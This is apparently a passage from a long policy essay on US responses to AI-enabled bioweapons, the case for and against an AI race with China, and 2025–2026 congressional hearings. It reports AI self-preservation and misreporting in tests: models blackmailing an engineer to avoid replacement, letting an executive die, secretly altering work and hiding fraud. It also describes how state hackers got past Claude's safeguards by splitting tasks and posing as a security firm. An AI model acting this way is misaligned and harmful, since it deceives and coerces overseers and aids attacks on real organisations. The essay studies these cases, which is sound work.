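President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. The push for screening continued, though slowly. Biden's screening framework was due to bind federally funded researchers from 26 April 2025. On 5 May, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. He also wanted screening to cover research without federal funding, which includes about a quarter of American work on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight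 of nucleic acid constructs*. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, better known for its language about winning a race, called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen, and for enforcement rather than voluntary promises.

Trump's order was mainly about gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens to understand them better. His administration has embraced the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory doing such work. Officials could therefore defend screening without mentioning AI, which they could not do for the reporting rule. This probably helped screening survive under a new president who wanted fewer obstacles to AI.

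OSTP then missed its deadline by 15 months. Former officials said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) that Biden's White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, but that after Trump's cuts and reorganisations, at times nobody there worked only on that. A White House official replied that the Biden policy had been inadequate and that the administration was strengthening it.

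The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, and its written requirements are stricter. Suppliers vouched for themselves under the old framework, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will now test the screening systems, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Screeners must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. Laboratory machines that print DNA will have to refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

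The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and NIST's part depends on funding. The policy also leaves out privately funded laboratories and companies. 王 reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026) that Esvelt, who had bought the DNA for Casagrande's box, welcomed the policy as a start but hoped suppliers would go further and screen every customer.

Bipartisan bills in both houses of Congress would require DNA synthesis screening across the whole market. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The AI companies gave up little by signing, because the new duties would fall mainly on the people who make and sell DNA.

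### Why the response was mostly defensive

Screening DNA orders was a fairly cheap remedy that was already available. DNA companies had screening software in the early 2000s and a common industry protocol by 2009. Many of them wanted binding rules because they had to compete with firms that didn't screen. The industry's screening arrangement also helped when Microsoft researchers found that AI could disguise dangerous sequences from the software. The researchers worked with others for two years to patch the gaps before publishing in October 2025.

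The existence of a remedy explains why the government chose defence, but not why nobody also tried to obtain the weapon. Software companies can patch their products too, yet the National Security Agency started using Mythos. A cheap remedy doesn't guarantee quick action either. Two decades passed between the advisory board's recommendation and a policy with serious penalties.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing or stockpiling these weapons. The ban alone is a weak explanation, because the Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that American intelligence agencies now state that other countries have active offensive programmes.

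Nixon seems to have ended the American biological weapons programme largely because the weapons had limited military value to the United States. The country already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, without the risk that a contagious disease would spread back to Americans. The Biological Weapons Convention cannot have persuaded him, because it did not exist yet.

Officials also had terrorists in mind rather than a rival state. According to ECRATS's *AI-made Bioweapons are the latest security obsession for the US* (2024), Bloomberg described the feared weapons as ones that somebody could make in a basement or a school laboratory, unlike those that militaries build in remote deserts. The argument that demonstrations speed up a race assumes that officials measure power against a rival. Here they had no lead to protect, because a state gains nothing by building a plague faster than a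 terrorist can. Vice President Kamala Harris spoke instead of a threat to everyone, warning that AI-enabled bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity", as quoted in CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024).

Fear of rival states also increased the demand for defence, however. Mehta and Hopkins say intelligence about foreign weapons programmes was one reason screening gained political support. They add that the discovery of an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas, run by Chinese nationals, led to calls for tighter biosecurity, especially for Chinese suppliers. This suggests that the weapon's poor military value mattered more than who people feared would use it, although we can't confidently separate the two from one case. Hacking differs on both counts, since spies can use it and rival states are good at it.

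There is no public evidence that the briefings led to an American offensive programme. This is only moderately reassuring, because such a programme would violate the Biological Weapons Convention and officials would hide it. The government's known acquisitions of AI in this field are for defence. OpenAI hosted more than 50 government experts in July 2025 to discuss using its systems against biological threats, and has been working to give officials a special version of GPT, called Rosalind, for that purpose. The Pentagon is using AI to develop pandemic defences faster and to deter biological warfare, partly by analysing billions of small changes to antibodies. A suspicious rival might still worry about this work, because knowing how to stop a pathogen can overlap with knowing how to use one.

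Competition is easier to find in biotechnology generally. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created before the briefings, recommended spending at least $15 billion over five years to keep the United States ahead of China. The same report endorsed DNA screening. In November 2025 the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission to speed up American science with AI. By July 2026 it was also restricting the most dangerous biological research, under a policy that calls for monitoring the risks from AI (Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)). The commission's plan and the Genesis Mission both count as acceleration, but they drew on commercial and scientific rivalry that had nothing to do with the briefings.

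## The case for winning the AI race, 2024–2025, and the evidence it used

The officials who worried about AI and biology in 2023 were mainly thinking of terrorists. Over the next two years, several prominent texts urged the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and some called for a race to AGI. These texts mostly use evidence other than demonstrations of danger, such as forecasts of what AI will become and signs of China's industrial strength. If demonstrations of danger drive the race, they should feature heavily in these texts.

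### What the race texts relied on

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* compares the coming contest over AI to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI systems to produce a century's worth of military inventions in less than a decade, and argues that a lead of one to three years could therefore make a war equally lopsided.

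His evidence about China was mostly about chips, electricity and theft rather than Chinese AI models, which he ranked with America's second tier at best. He pointed out that Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, which was older but good enough for training large models. In the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He argued that China could steal what it lacked because American AI companies guarded their secrets so badly.

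In *The Project*, another chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner predicts "genuinely terrifying demonstrations of AI", perhaps a system that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself. He expects officials to conclude that AI is a decisive military technology and ask whether they need a new Manhattan Project. He then expects the leading companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government effort by 2027 or 2028. He also lists other likely triggers, including soaring AI revenues and the discovery of Chinese spies inside American laboratories.

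This is the accelerant argument made as a forecast with dates. Part of it has held up, since Mythos alarmed Washington in the spring of 2026, about when Aschenbrenner expected concern there to grow. But the White House responded with voluntary reviews and did not merge any laboratories. His forecast runs until 2028, so it is too early to judge the rest.

In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI. It was the first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Under the proposal, Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its top priority rating.

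The commission's key findings on AI were much less urgent than its recommendation. It found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and models, that each country had some advantages in data, and that China's success was mixed. The urgency came from a belief stated in the chapter's opening lines, that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power. Someone who believes that can want a crash programme even when their own country is ahead.

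### DeepSeek and the assumption of surprise

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. The release showed officials what a rival could do, so it was evidence about who was ahead rather than a demonstration of danger. It is also the obvious candidate for the event that seriously started the race.

The dates don't support that for the commission, which had called for its programme two months earlier. In February 2025 Axios asked two commissioners whether DeepSeek had made them feel more urgency (*US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025)). Michael Kuiken replied that when he first proposed the programme, he had told his colleagues to assume China could surprise them at any time. He didn't want to wait for intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they thought.

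Kuiken's assumption makes the case for racing very hard to weaken with evidence, because a strong Chinese model confirms the assumption and a weak one may only mean that the surprise has yet to come. The other commissioner, Randall Schriver, called the timing of DeepSeek's release "really quite helpful" because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. He treated the release as support for those controls, but the argument for faster AI development had not depended on it.

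Axios also asked about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks along the way, but said most people would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government. He had been asked whether anyone could control the system, and he answered by saying who should own it. This is a single answer from an edited interview, and Kuiken did not raise the danger himself. Still, it shows how easily someone who sees AI as a competition between countries can fit a warning about loss of control into that view.

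The commission has since raised economic concerns. *Two Loops*, a research paper it published in March 2026, warns that China can collect valuable data from its factories by using open AI models that need less computing power. Controls on the chips used to train new models might not prevent this.

DeepSeek could have had more influence on the Trump administration, whose main statements came after it. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would be won by building, not by hand-wringing about safety. The AI Action Plan followed in July, with "Winning the Race" in its title. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the plan's statement that it is "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win. We can't tell from slogans like these what persuaded the people who chose the policy. The administration was also hostile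 to AI regulation before it made either statement, as Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January.

### Why a careful state might want to race

Aschenbrenner takes the dangers of AI seriously, and his case is stronger for it. In its best form, the argument runs as follows.

1. Whoever controls superintelligence first may be able to overpower everyone else, so a small lead could be decisive.
2. A capable rival will not stop, and a treaty would not hold it, because either side could gain a huge advantage by cheating for a few months.
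3. A country that is far ahead can afford to slow down for safety, while one that is level with its rival cannot.
4. Slowing down early therefore hands control to the less careful side, and the careful side should build the largest lead it can.

In the third step, danger becomes a reason for speed. Suppose AI systems have begun to improve themselves and researchers need six months to make sure they can still control them. A country with a two-year lead could take the six months and still be 18 months ahead, while one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. Aschenbrenner describes using lead time for safety work as "cashing in" part of the lead.

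On this reasoning, evidence that AI systems deceive their operators makes a lead more valuable, because the country will need more time at the end of the race. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues somewhat supports this step, because its leader becomes more careful as its lead grows. But the model assigns capabilities at random, so it can't be used to predict whether a government's attempt to enlarge its lead will work, or whether the rival will speed up too.

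Aschenbrenner bases his doubts about treaties on a comparison with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the superpowers cut their arsenals but kept thousands of weapons each, so either side would have gained almost nothing by secretly building a few more. If they had agreed to have no nuclear weapons at all, a secret crash programme could have given one of them total superiority. He thinks an agreement to hold back on superintelligence would carry a similar risk. He proposes negotiating after the United States has clearly won, when it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

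He admits that the period before that victory would be extremely dangerous, because a country about to lose would have a strong reason to strike first.

### Deterrence from the same danger

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) built a different strategy around that weakness. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt had led the 2021 commission that warned of losing to China, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI. The paper accepts that AI may decide the balance of power but opposes a national project to win the race outright.

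Hendrycks and colleagues start with a country watching its rival build superintelligence. The rival could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Either way, the country has reason to stop the project, and they think it could do so fairly easily. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

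The sabotage would escalate in stages. Spies would first read a company's internal messages, and then insiders or hackers would quietly spoil a model's training. Training is unpredictable even when nobody interferes, which would help to hide the attack. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it. Burying the data centres would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

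An American Manhattan Project for AI would be a conspicuous target. Unlike the 1940s project, it could not stay secret, because satellites could find the site and many of the leading researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. China, the country most able to disrupt the project, would see it as a bid for permanent supremacy. Hendrycks and colleagues expect extreme escalation as the typical result.

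Under their alternative, each side would hold back its most ambitious projects as long as both knew that sabotage was likely. They want governments to agree on what counts as a threatening project, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake. Among the five responses, the threat of sabotage is a form of denial meant to produce restraint on both sides. The strategy also includes competitive measures, such as building more chip factories at home and expanding military use of AI.

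The paper reports that some AI systems without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests, and it uses this to argue for keeping such systems away from terrorists. These test results support defence and denial against terrorists, much as the biological briefings did in 2023. The paper's case for superpower rivalry rests instead on forecasts of weapons that might exist one day, such as sensors that could find every nuclear submarine.

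Hendrycks and colleagues argue directly that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities speed up a race when they reject a voluntary moratorium. Some campaigners propose that all countries pause once tests find a hazardous ability such as hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities", so the test result that should trigger the pause would make it less likely. This is plausible for hacking but too sweeping as a general rule, because the United States gave up biological weapons that it judged to have little military value.

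Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in deterrence but doubt that it would last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let people train powerful systems without enormous data centres, leaving saboteurs with no clear target. Companies might also keep hackers out so well that only missiles could stop their work. Deterrence requires both governments to believe that advanced AI is either very dangerous or decisive, and to know that the other believes it. A government that had missed the warning could press ahead and provoke an attack it did not expect.

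### The objections to racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer the most systematic reply to the race argument. They begin with the version that treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, no matter what the other does. They then revise the payoffs in two steps. The payoffs represent only which outcomes each country prefers.

| What the two countries do | The racers' view | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting that a lead is decisive |
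|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it has only stopped being strictly dominant. In the last column, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a country unsure of its rival would still race. If racing alone were worth even slightly less than mutual restraint, say 2.9, the two countries would be in the Trust world of Roussel and colleagues, where each holds back if it expects the other to.

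The paper's better argument, which is not in the table, is that a country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race, because it changes what the rival expects and fears. Those who say a race is inevitable may therefore help start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was under way in 2025. Governments were spending little on the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download.

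*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* took a similar view in October 2026. It finds no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of such a race came almost entirely from American-linked actors. It also notes that Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be surprising if the US government put winning above everything else.

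But the public record can't establish China's intentions, because governments can start such work in secret, as Stalin did when he restarted nuclear research in 1942. One of the 2025 indicators has also weakened. According to Anthropic, some Chinese companies were starting to keep their best models to themselves by May 2026.

Aschenbrenner and his critics agree on a good deal. He wrote in 2024 about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese government recognized the importance of AGI, so he did not think it had yet. They disagree about what would make it do so. He expects AI progress to be enough, whatever Washington says, while his critics fear that American talk of a race will be the cause. A Chinese official who saw an impressive American demonstration might respond to the system, to the speech that came with it, or to both.

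Some researchers doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country may need to be many steps ahead, not one, to dominate its rivals. They cite work by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that past general-purpose technologies quickly produced military dominance. On this view, armies still need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to build. A rival could also steal the leading model. American AI companies generally rated two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the fifth level would reliably stop a determined major power.

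James Fearon, another political scientist, argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, no lead in AI would let one nuclear power disarm another. He also asks how anyone can usefully define something nobody can yet conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that people once found viruses hard to conceive of too. It adds that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

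Supporters of racing can reply that AI which improves itself might give one country a huge lead within months. This is their best reply, and AI progress since 2024 has made it easier to believe. But such fast improvement would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no country would hold the advantage. The hacking skill of models like Mythos shows that AI can be a powerful weapon, but not that it would be a decisive one, because defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws in their own software.

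Other critics focus on how a race affects safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, including a preventive war and deliberate misuse by whoever controls AGI. Solving the technical problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend would remove only one of the five. They add that testing a system for danger is of little use to a country that can't stop development when the test finds a danger. A race could therefore make demonstrations of dangerous capabilities less useful, even if officials were still free to watch them.

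In an essay on deregulation, Abiri objects that a government that scraps its safety rules gives up lasting protection for an advantage that competitors can erase within months. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, went further and argued that the language of AI safety was being used to lower safety thresholds, especially for military AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues share some of that worry. They fear that officials afraid of falling behind would accept a chance of more than 10% of losing control, and contrast this with Arthur Compton, who supposedly set the limit for igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. (That figure comes from the same disputed interview with Pearl Buck as his remark about Nazi slavery.)

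*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* challenges Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead in the race to work on safety. The United States would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a war. Then it would have to frighten the Chinese government into accepting American safety rules, or overthrow it. An American monopoly might also let a would-be dictator take over the United States. Finally, the winner would have to want to slow down, and the paper finds little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. Trump's voluntary reviews are slight evidence against that judgement, but they are far shorter than the six-month pause Aschenbrenner had in mind.

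The paper also describes a route to safety that doesn't require a lead in AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. A country that learned how to keep AI systems under control could share its methods for the same reason.

### Danger and competition in one message

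AI companies have used the race argument for several purposes. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI opposed some limits on using copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China. That argument does not depend on any AI system being dangerous. Anthropic combined arguments about danger and competition on 14 May 2026, five weeks after it announced Mythos and a week before Trump postponed his order on reviewing new models.

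Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls, and its AI models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic urges policymakers to act quickly to bring about the first.

Much of the urgency comes from the Mythos model. Anthropic reports that the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025. The company then says that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic thus uses the same hacking ability to show what AI can do for defenders and to argue for staying ahead of China.

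Anthropic also uses findings about the safety of Chinese models. An American government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. These findings justify concern about what people could do with the models. In an argument about competition, they also encourage officials to see the rival as the careless one. That belief produces the "saviour premium" in Tan's model and makes going first look more responsible.

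Nearly all the measures Anthropic asks for would deny China access to AI technology. It wants the government to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese access to data centres abroad, and deter Chinese companies from training their models on the answers of American ones, known as distillation. It also wants the United States to export more of its own AI. These measures would hold back Anthropic's competitors, so the company has both a commercial and a political interest in them. They would not count as racing under the definition used here, because Anthropic doesn't ask for weaker safety tests. It warns that a close contest would push companies to skip such tests and make governments reluctant to require them.

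Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it sees no finish line after which one side has won for good. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they will go best while the United States is far ahead. The critics would expect pursuing that lead to make China less willing to talk.

Like Aschenbrenner's, the proposal makes safety depend on a large lead, but it is vaguer about how anyone would use that lead. Anthropic says the extra time would let democracies set rules for AI. But in its hopeful scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, so nobody has yet used any of it to slow down.

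## Deception tests and an AI-run spying campaign before the US Congress, 2025–2026

Anthropic was raising AI's dangers and national-security competition together in testimony to Congress well before it published *2028*. In June 2025 one of its founders told a House committee about an AI model that had blackmailed its boss to avoid being replaced. In December its head of national security told a Senate subcommittee how Chinese spies had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Congress thus heard about a misbehaviour demonstration and an offensive one within six months, largely from the same company, which helps show whether legislators respond differently to the two kinds.

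### The blackmail tests

In May 2025 Anthropic published a safety report on a new model, Claude Opus 4, that included the results of a test set in an invented company. Claude acted as an assistant at the company and could read its emails, which revealed that a newer system would soon replace Claude and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The testers also prompted Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. Fortune (2025) reported that in most runs Claude threatened to expose the affair if the engineer went ahead with the replacement.

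The next month Anthropic described similar tests on 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both used blackmail 96% of the time. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. In a harsher version, a model could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life. Most of the models were willing to let the executive die when he threatened both their goals and their existence.

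Anthropic acknowledged that the tests were artificial. Its researchers had deliberately limited the models to a choice between failing and doing harm, and they called the lethal version "extremely contrived". In real offices, there are usually other options, such as raising a complaint.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) made a deeper criticism, comparing research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers had believed that chimpanzees could form sentences, until the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimp called Nim and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting his signs. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute, wanted proper control conditions, fewer anecdotes and less talk of what models "want", but they did not dismiss the danger. Their criticism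 is fair when applied to the blackmail figures, which show how models behave in one carefully written story and provide very little evidence of how often an AI assistant would blackmail anyone at work.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, was much harsher in 2026. In Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he says that the researchers rewrote their prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, and that nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild" a year later. The second claim is shaky. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software library. This was not quite blackmail, but the agent was trying to coerce him into changing his mind.

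Both the accelerant argument and the caution argument depend on officials believing what they are shown, so neither allows for Sacks's reaction. An official who thinks the testers staged the result has no reason to slow down or speed up because of it.

Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, meaning it never blackmailed anyone, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The technical account, also titled *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), traces the earlier blackmail to a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When the model was put in charge of email in a dramatic plot, it fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI.

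Training the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well reduced misbehaviour across three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a person facing a dilemma worked equally well with far less data.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on near copies of a test can stop the bad behavior the test looks for without fixing its underlying cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. This is close to the false reassurance Karnofsky had feared, although here the developer noticed the problem and published it.

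A legislator may hear that the blackmail problem has been solved, which is true of one test, but other failures remain. Lynch and colleagues tested 2026 models from six developers in new fictional scenarios and found some that secretly altered work they objected to, helped a user hide fraud, or mislabelled data to influence what happened next. The researchers were looking for failures, so their results don't show how common such behaviour is.

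### The June 2025 hearing

On 25 June 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy and one of its founders, described the blackmail test to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee had announced the session a week earlier in House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), whose full title ended with the words "in the AI Arms Race". Members of this committee would have talked about beating China whatever the witnesses said, so how they used the tests once somebody had mentioned them is more telling evidence.

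Clark presented the blackmail as a fault in every major developer's models and then drew a national distinction. In his written testimony, Clark (2025), in *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, says of this kind of risk that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". He asked Congress for three things:

- stronger controls on exports of advanced chips to China (denial);
- more money for federal testing of AI models, including for behaviour like the blackmail (a step towards restraint, though the tests would be voluntary);
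- faster adoption of AI by government, above all by the intelligence agencies (acquisition).

All 18 American intelligence agencies already had a version of Claude that refused less often when handling classified material. Clark argued that wider use would improve both the agencies' defences and their "offensive preparedness", and a demonstration of an AI system turning on its employer became part of that case.

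Anthropic's own results don't support the contrast with China, at least on blackmail, because DeepSeek-R1 blackmailed people less often than Claude did. Clark had better evidence on misuse. Of 24 worrying questions about biological weapons, an updated DeepSeek model refused four, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. But a model that refuses every malicious user can still deceive the people who run it.

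Only two members asked about the tests directly. In the hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), Republican Neal Dunn said he found the blackmail disturbing and asked whether he should worry. Clark told him not to, because American companies do this research and publish it. He said the severe risks could come from Chinese models, where nobody would know. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could behave well for six months and then change.

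The discussion had moved in two steps from a finding about an American model to a question about Chinese ones, and the witness had changed the subject. His reason was weaker than it sounded, since Anthropic itself had just tested DeepSeek's model for blackmail. His statement to Dunn that an Anthropic team would need about a month to check one model for hidden triggers was better supported. Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better.

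The other member was Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat. He opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* in which humans fight a rogue AI army, and later got Clark to confirm that a model had let a fictional man die to save itself. Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people know it is safe, and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to follow human values and the law. In the same opening statement, he introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI models out of the federal government and warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI.

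The rest of the committee divided roughly as follows, where "caution" means concern about what AI might do to everyone and "urgency" means concern that China might get ahead.

| Member | What they said or asked | Leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Jill Tokuda (Democrat) | Could any country, including the United States, lose control of its AI? | Caution |
| Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Should outside checks be compulsory for high-risk uses? | Caution |
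| Raja Krishnamoorthi (Democrat) | No release until AI is safe, and no Chinese domination of AGI | Both |
| Seth Moulton (Democrat) | Wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions, but thought America had to win the race to get it | Both |
| Neal Dunn (Republican) | Disturbed by the blackmail, then asked about hidden behaviour in Chinese AI | Both |
| Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Wanted government out of innovators' way, but accepted a red line at AI that builds its own successors | Both |
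| Dusty Johnson (Republican) | Would getting safety right make America lose? | Urgency |
| Ritchie Torres (Democrat) | Wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project | Urgency |

The chairman, John Moolenaar, and three other Republicans also spoke mainly about winning, while two Democrats asked about propaganda and jobs.

Johnson's remarks came closest to supporting the argument that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities speed up a race. He suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members, and immediately said that the country had to win. But he was repeating a warning he attributed to another witness, that losing the race could set off a global crisis, and was not talking about blackmail. The fear behind his call to win came from this forecast about a rival, which was not based on a demonstration.

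When Johnson asked whether safety would make America lose the race, the witnesses disagreed. Clark compared safety to airbags and seat belts, which helped the car industry grow. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, said that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down. He suspected, but offered no evidence, that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks.

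The blackmail test most clearly supported the case for caution in an exchange with Moran. Moran asked how the United States could benefit from AI that does its own AI research while keeping China from getting it. Clark answered that nobody should want a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its successor. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now lobbies on AI policy, called that kind of self-improvement the clear red line. Moran agreed completely, but he had asked for a line that China must not cross, and he ended by repeating that America had to win.

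Beall reconciled the two views by telling the committee that the United States was in two races. The first was the contest with China for money and military power, where he recommended "deregulation and acceleration". The second was the approach of superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time. For that race he wanted classified government tests for loss of control and, if uncontrollable systems seemed close, a narrow dialogue with Beijing. This position is coherent as long as the two races involve different systems, but in 2025 the same few companies were competing in both, often with the same models.

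Khanna raised the firmest restraint under discussion, which was to make some outside verification compulsory. Clark said it was too early because government and industry had yet to agree on the tests, though he hoped they would within a year. Clark had presented the most alarming evidence at the hearing, but he wanted less regulation than Khanna was ready to consider.

The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thought there was still far too much obsession with beating China, but counted the hearing as progress. That seems right, because even on a committee set up to compete with China, half a dozen members spoke about AI itself as a danger. The tests helped some of them do so, but hardly anyone gave up the race as a result.

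### The spying campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. It investigated for ten days, closed accounts, warned the targets and contacted the authorities. On 13 November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes the activity with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had tried to get into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

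People chose the targets and built the software that directed the attacks. They got round Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, from surveying networks to sorting stolen data, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. Claude made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

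The spying campaign could not be called contrived, since real spies had attacked real organisations. But it was harder to check than the blackmail tests because Anthropic held nearly all the evidence. Anthropic first reported that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* collects outside experts' doubts. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's report gave defenders no technical traces to look for and described methods that existing tools could already detect. Jen Easterly, former head of the main American civilian cyber-defence agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks the AI had sped up and which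 ordinary hacking software would have done just as well.

Anthropic conceded some of this. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat-intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the controlling software was the hardest part and that people had done it. People also checked Claude's findings before it moved to the next step. He estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. The 80–90% figure is a poor measure of the AI's independence, because the remaining 10–20% included the most difficult and important decisions. But governments still have reason to take seriously a tool that lets one operator do the work of about ten.

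Klein's evidence against China included overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and a list of targets that would have suited China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked office hours and took a Chinese holiday off. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that China does not support hacking.

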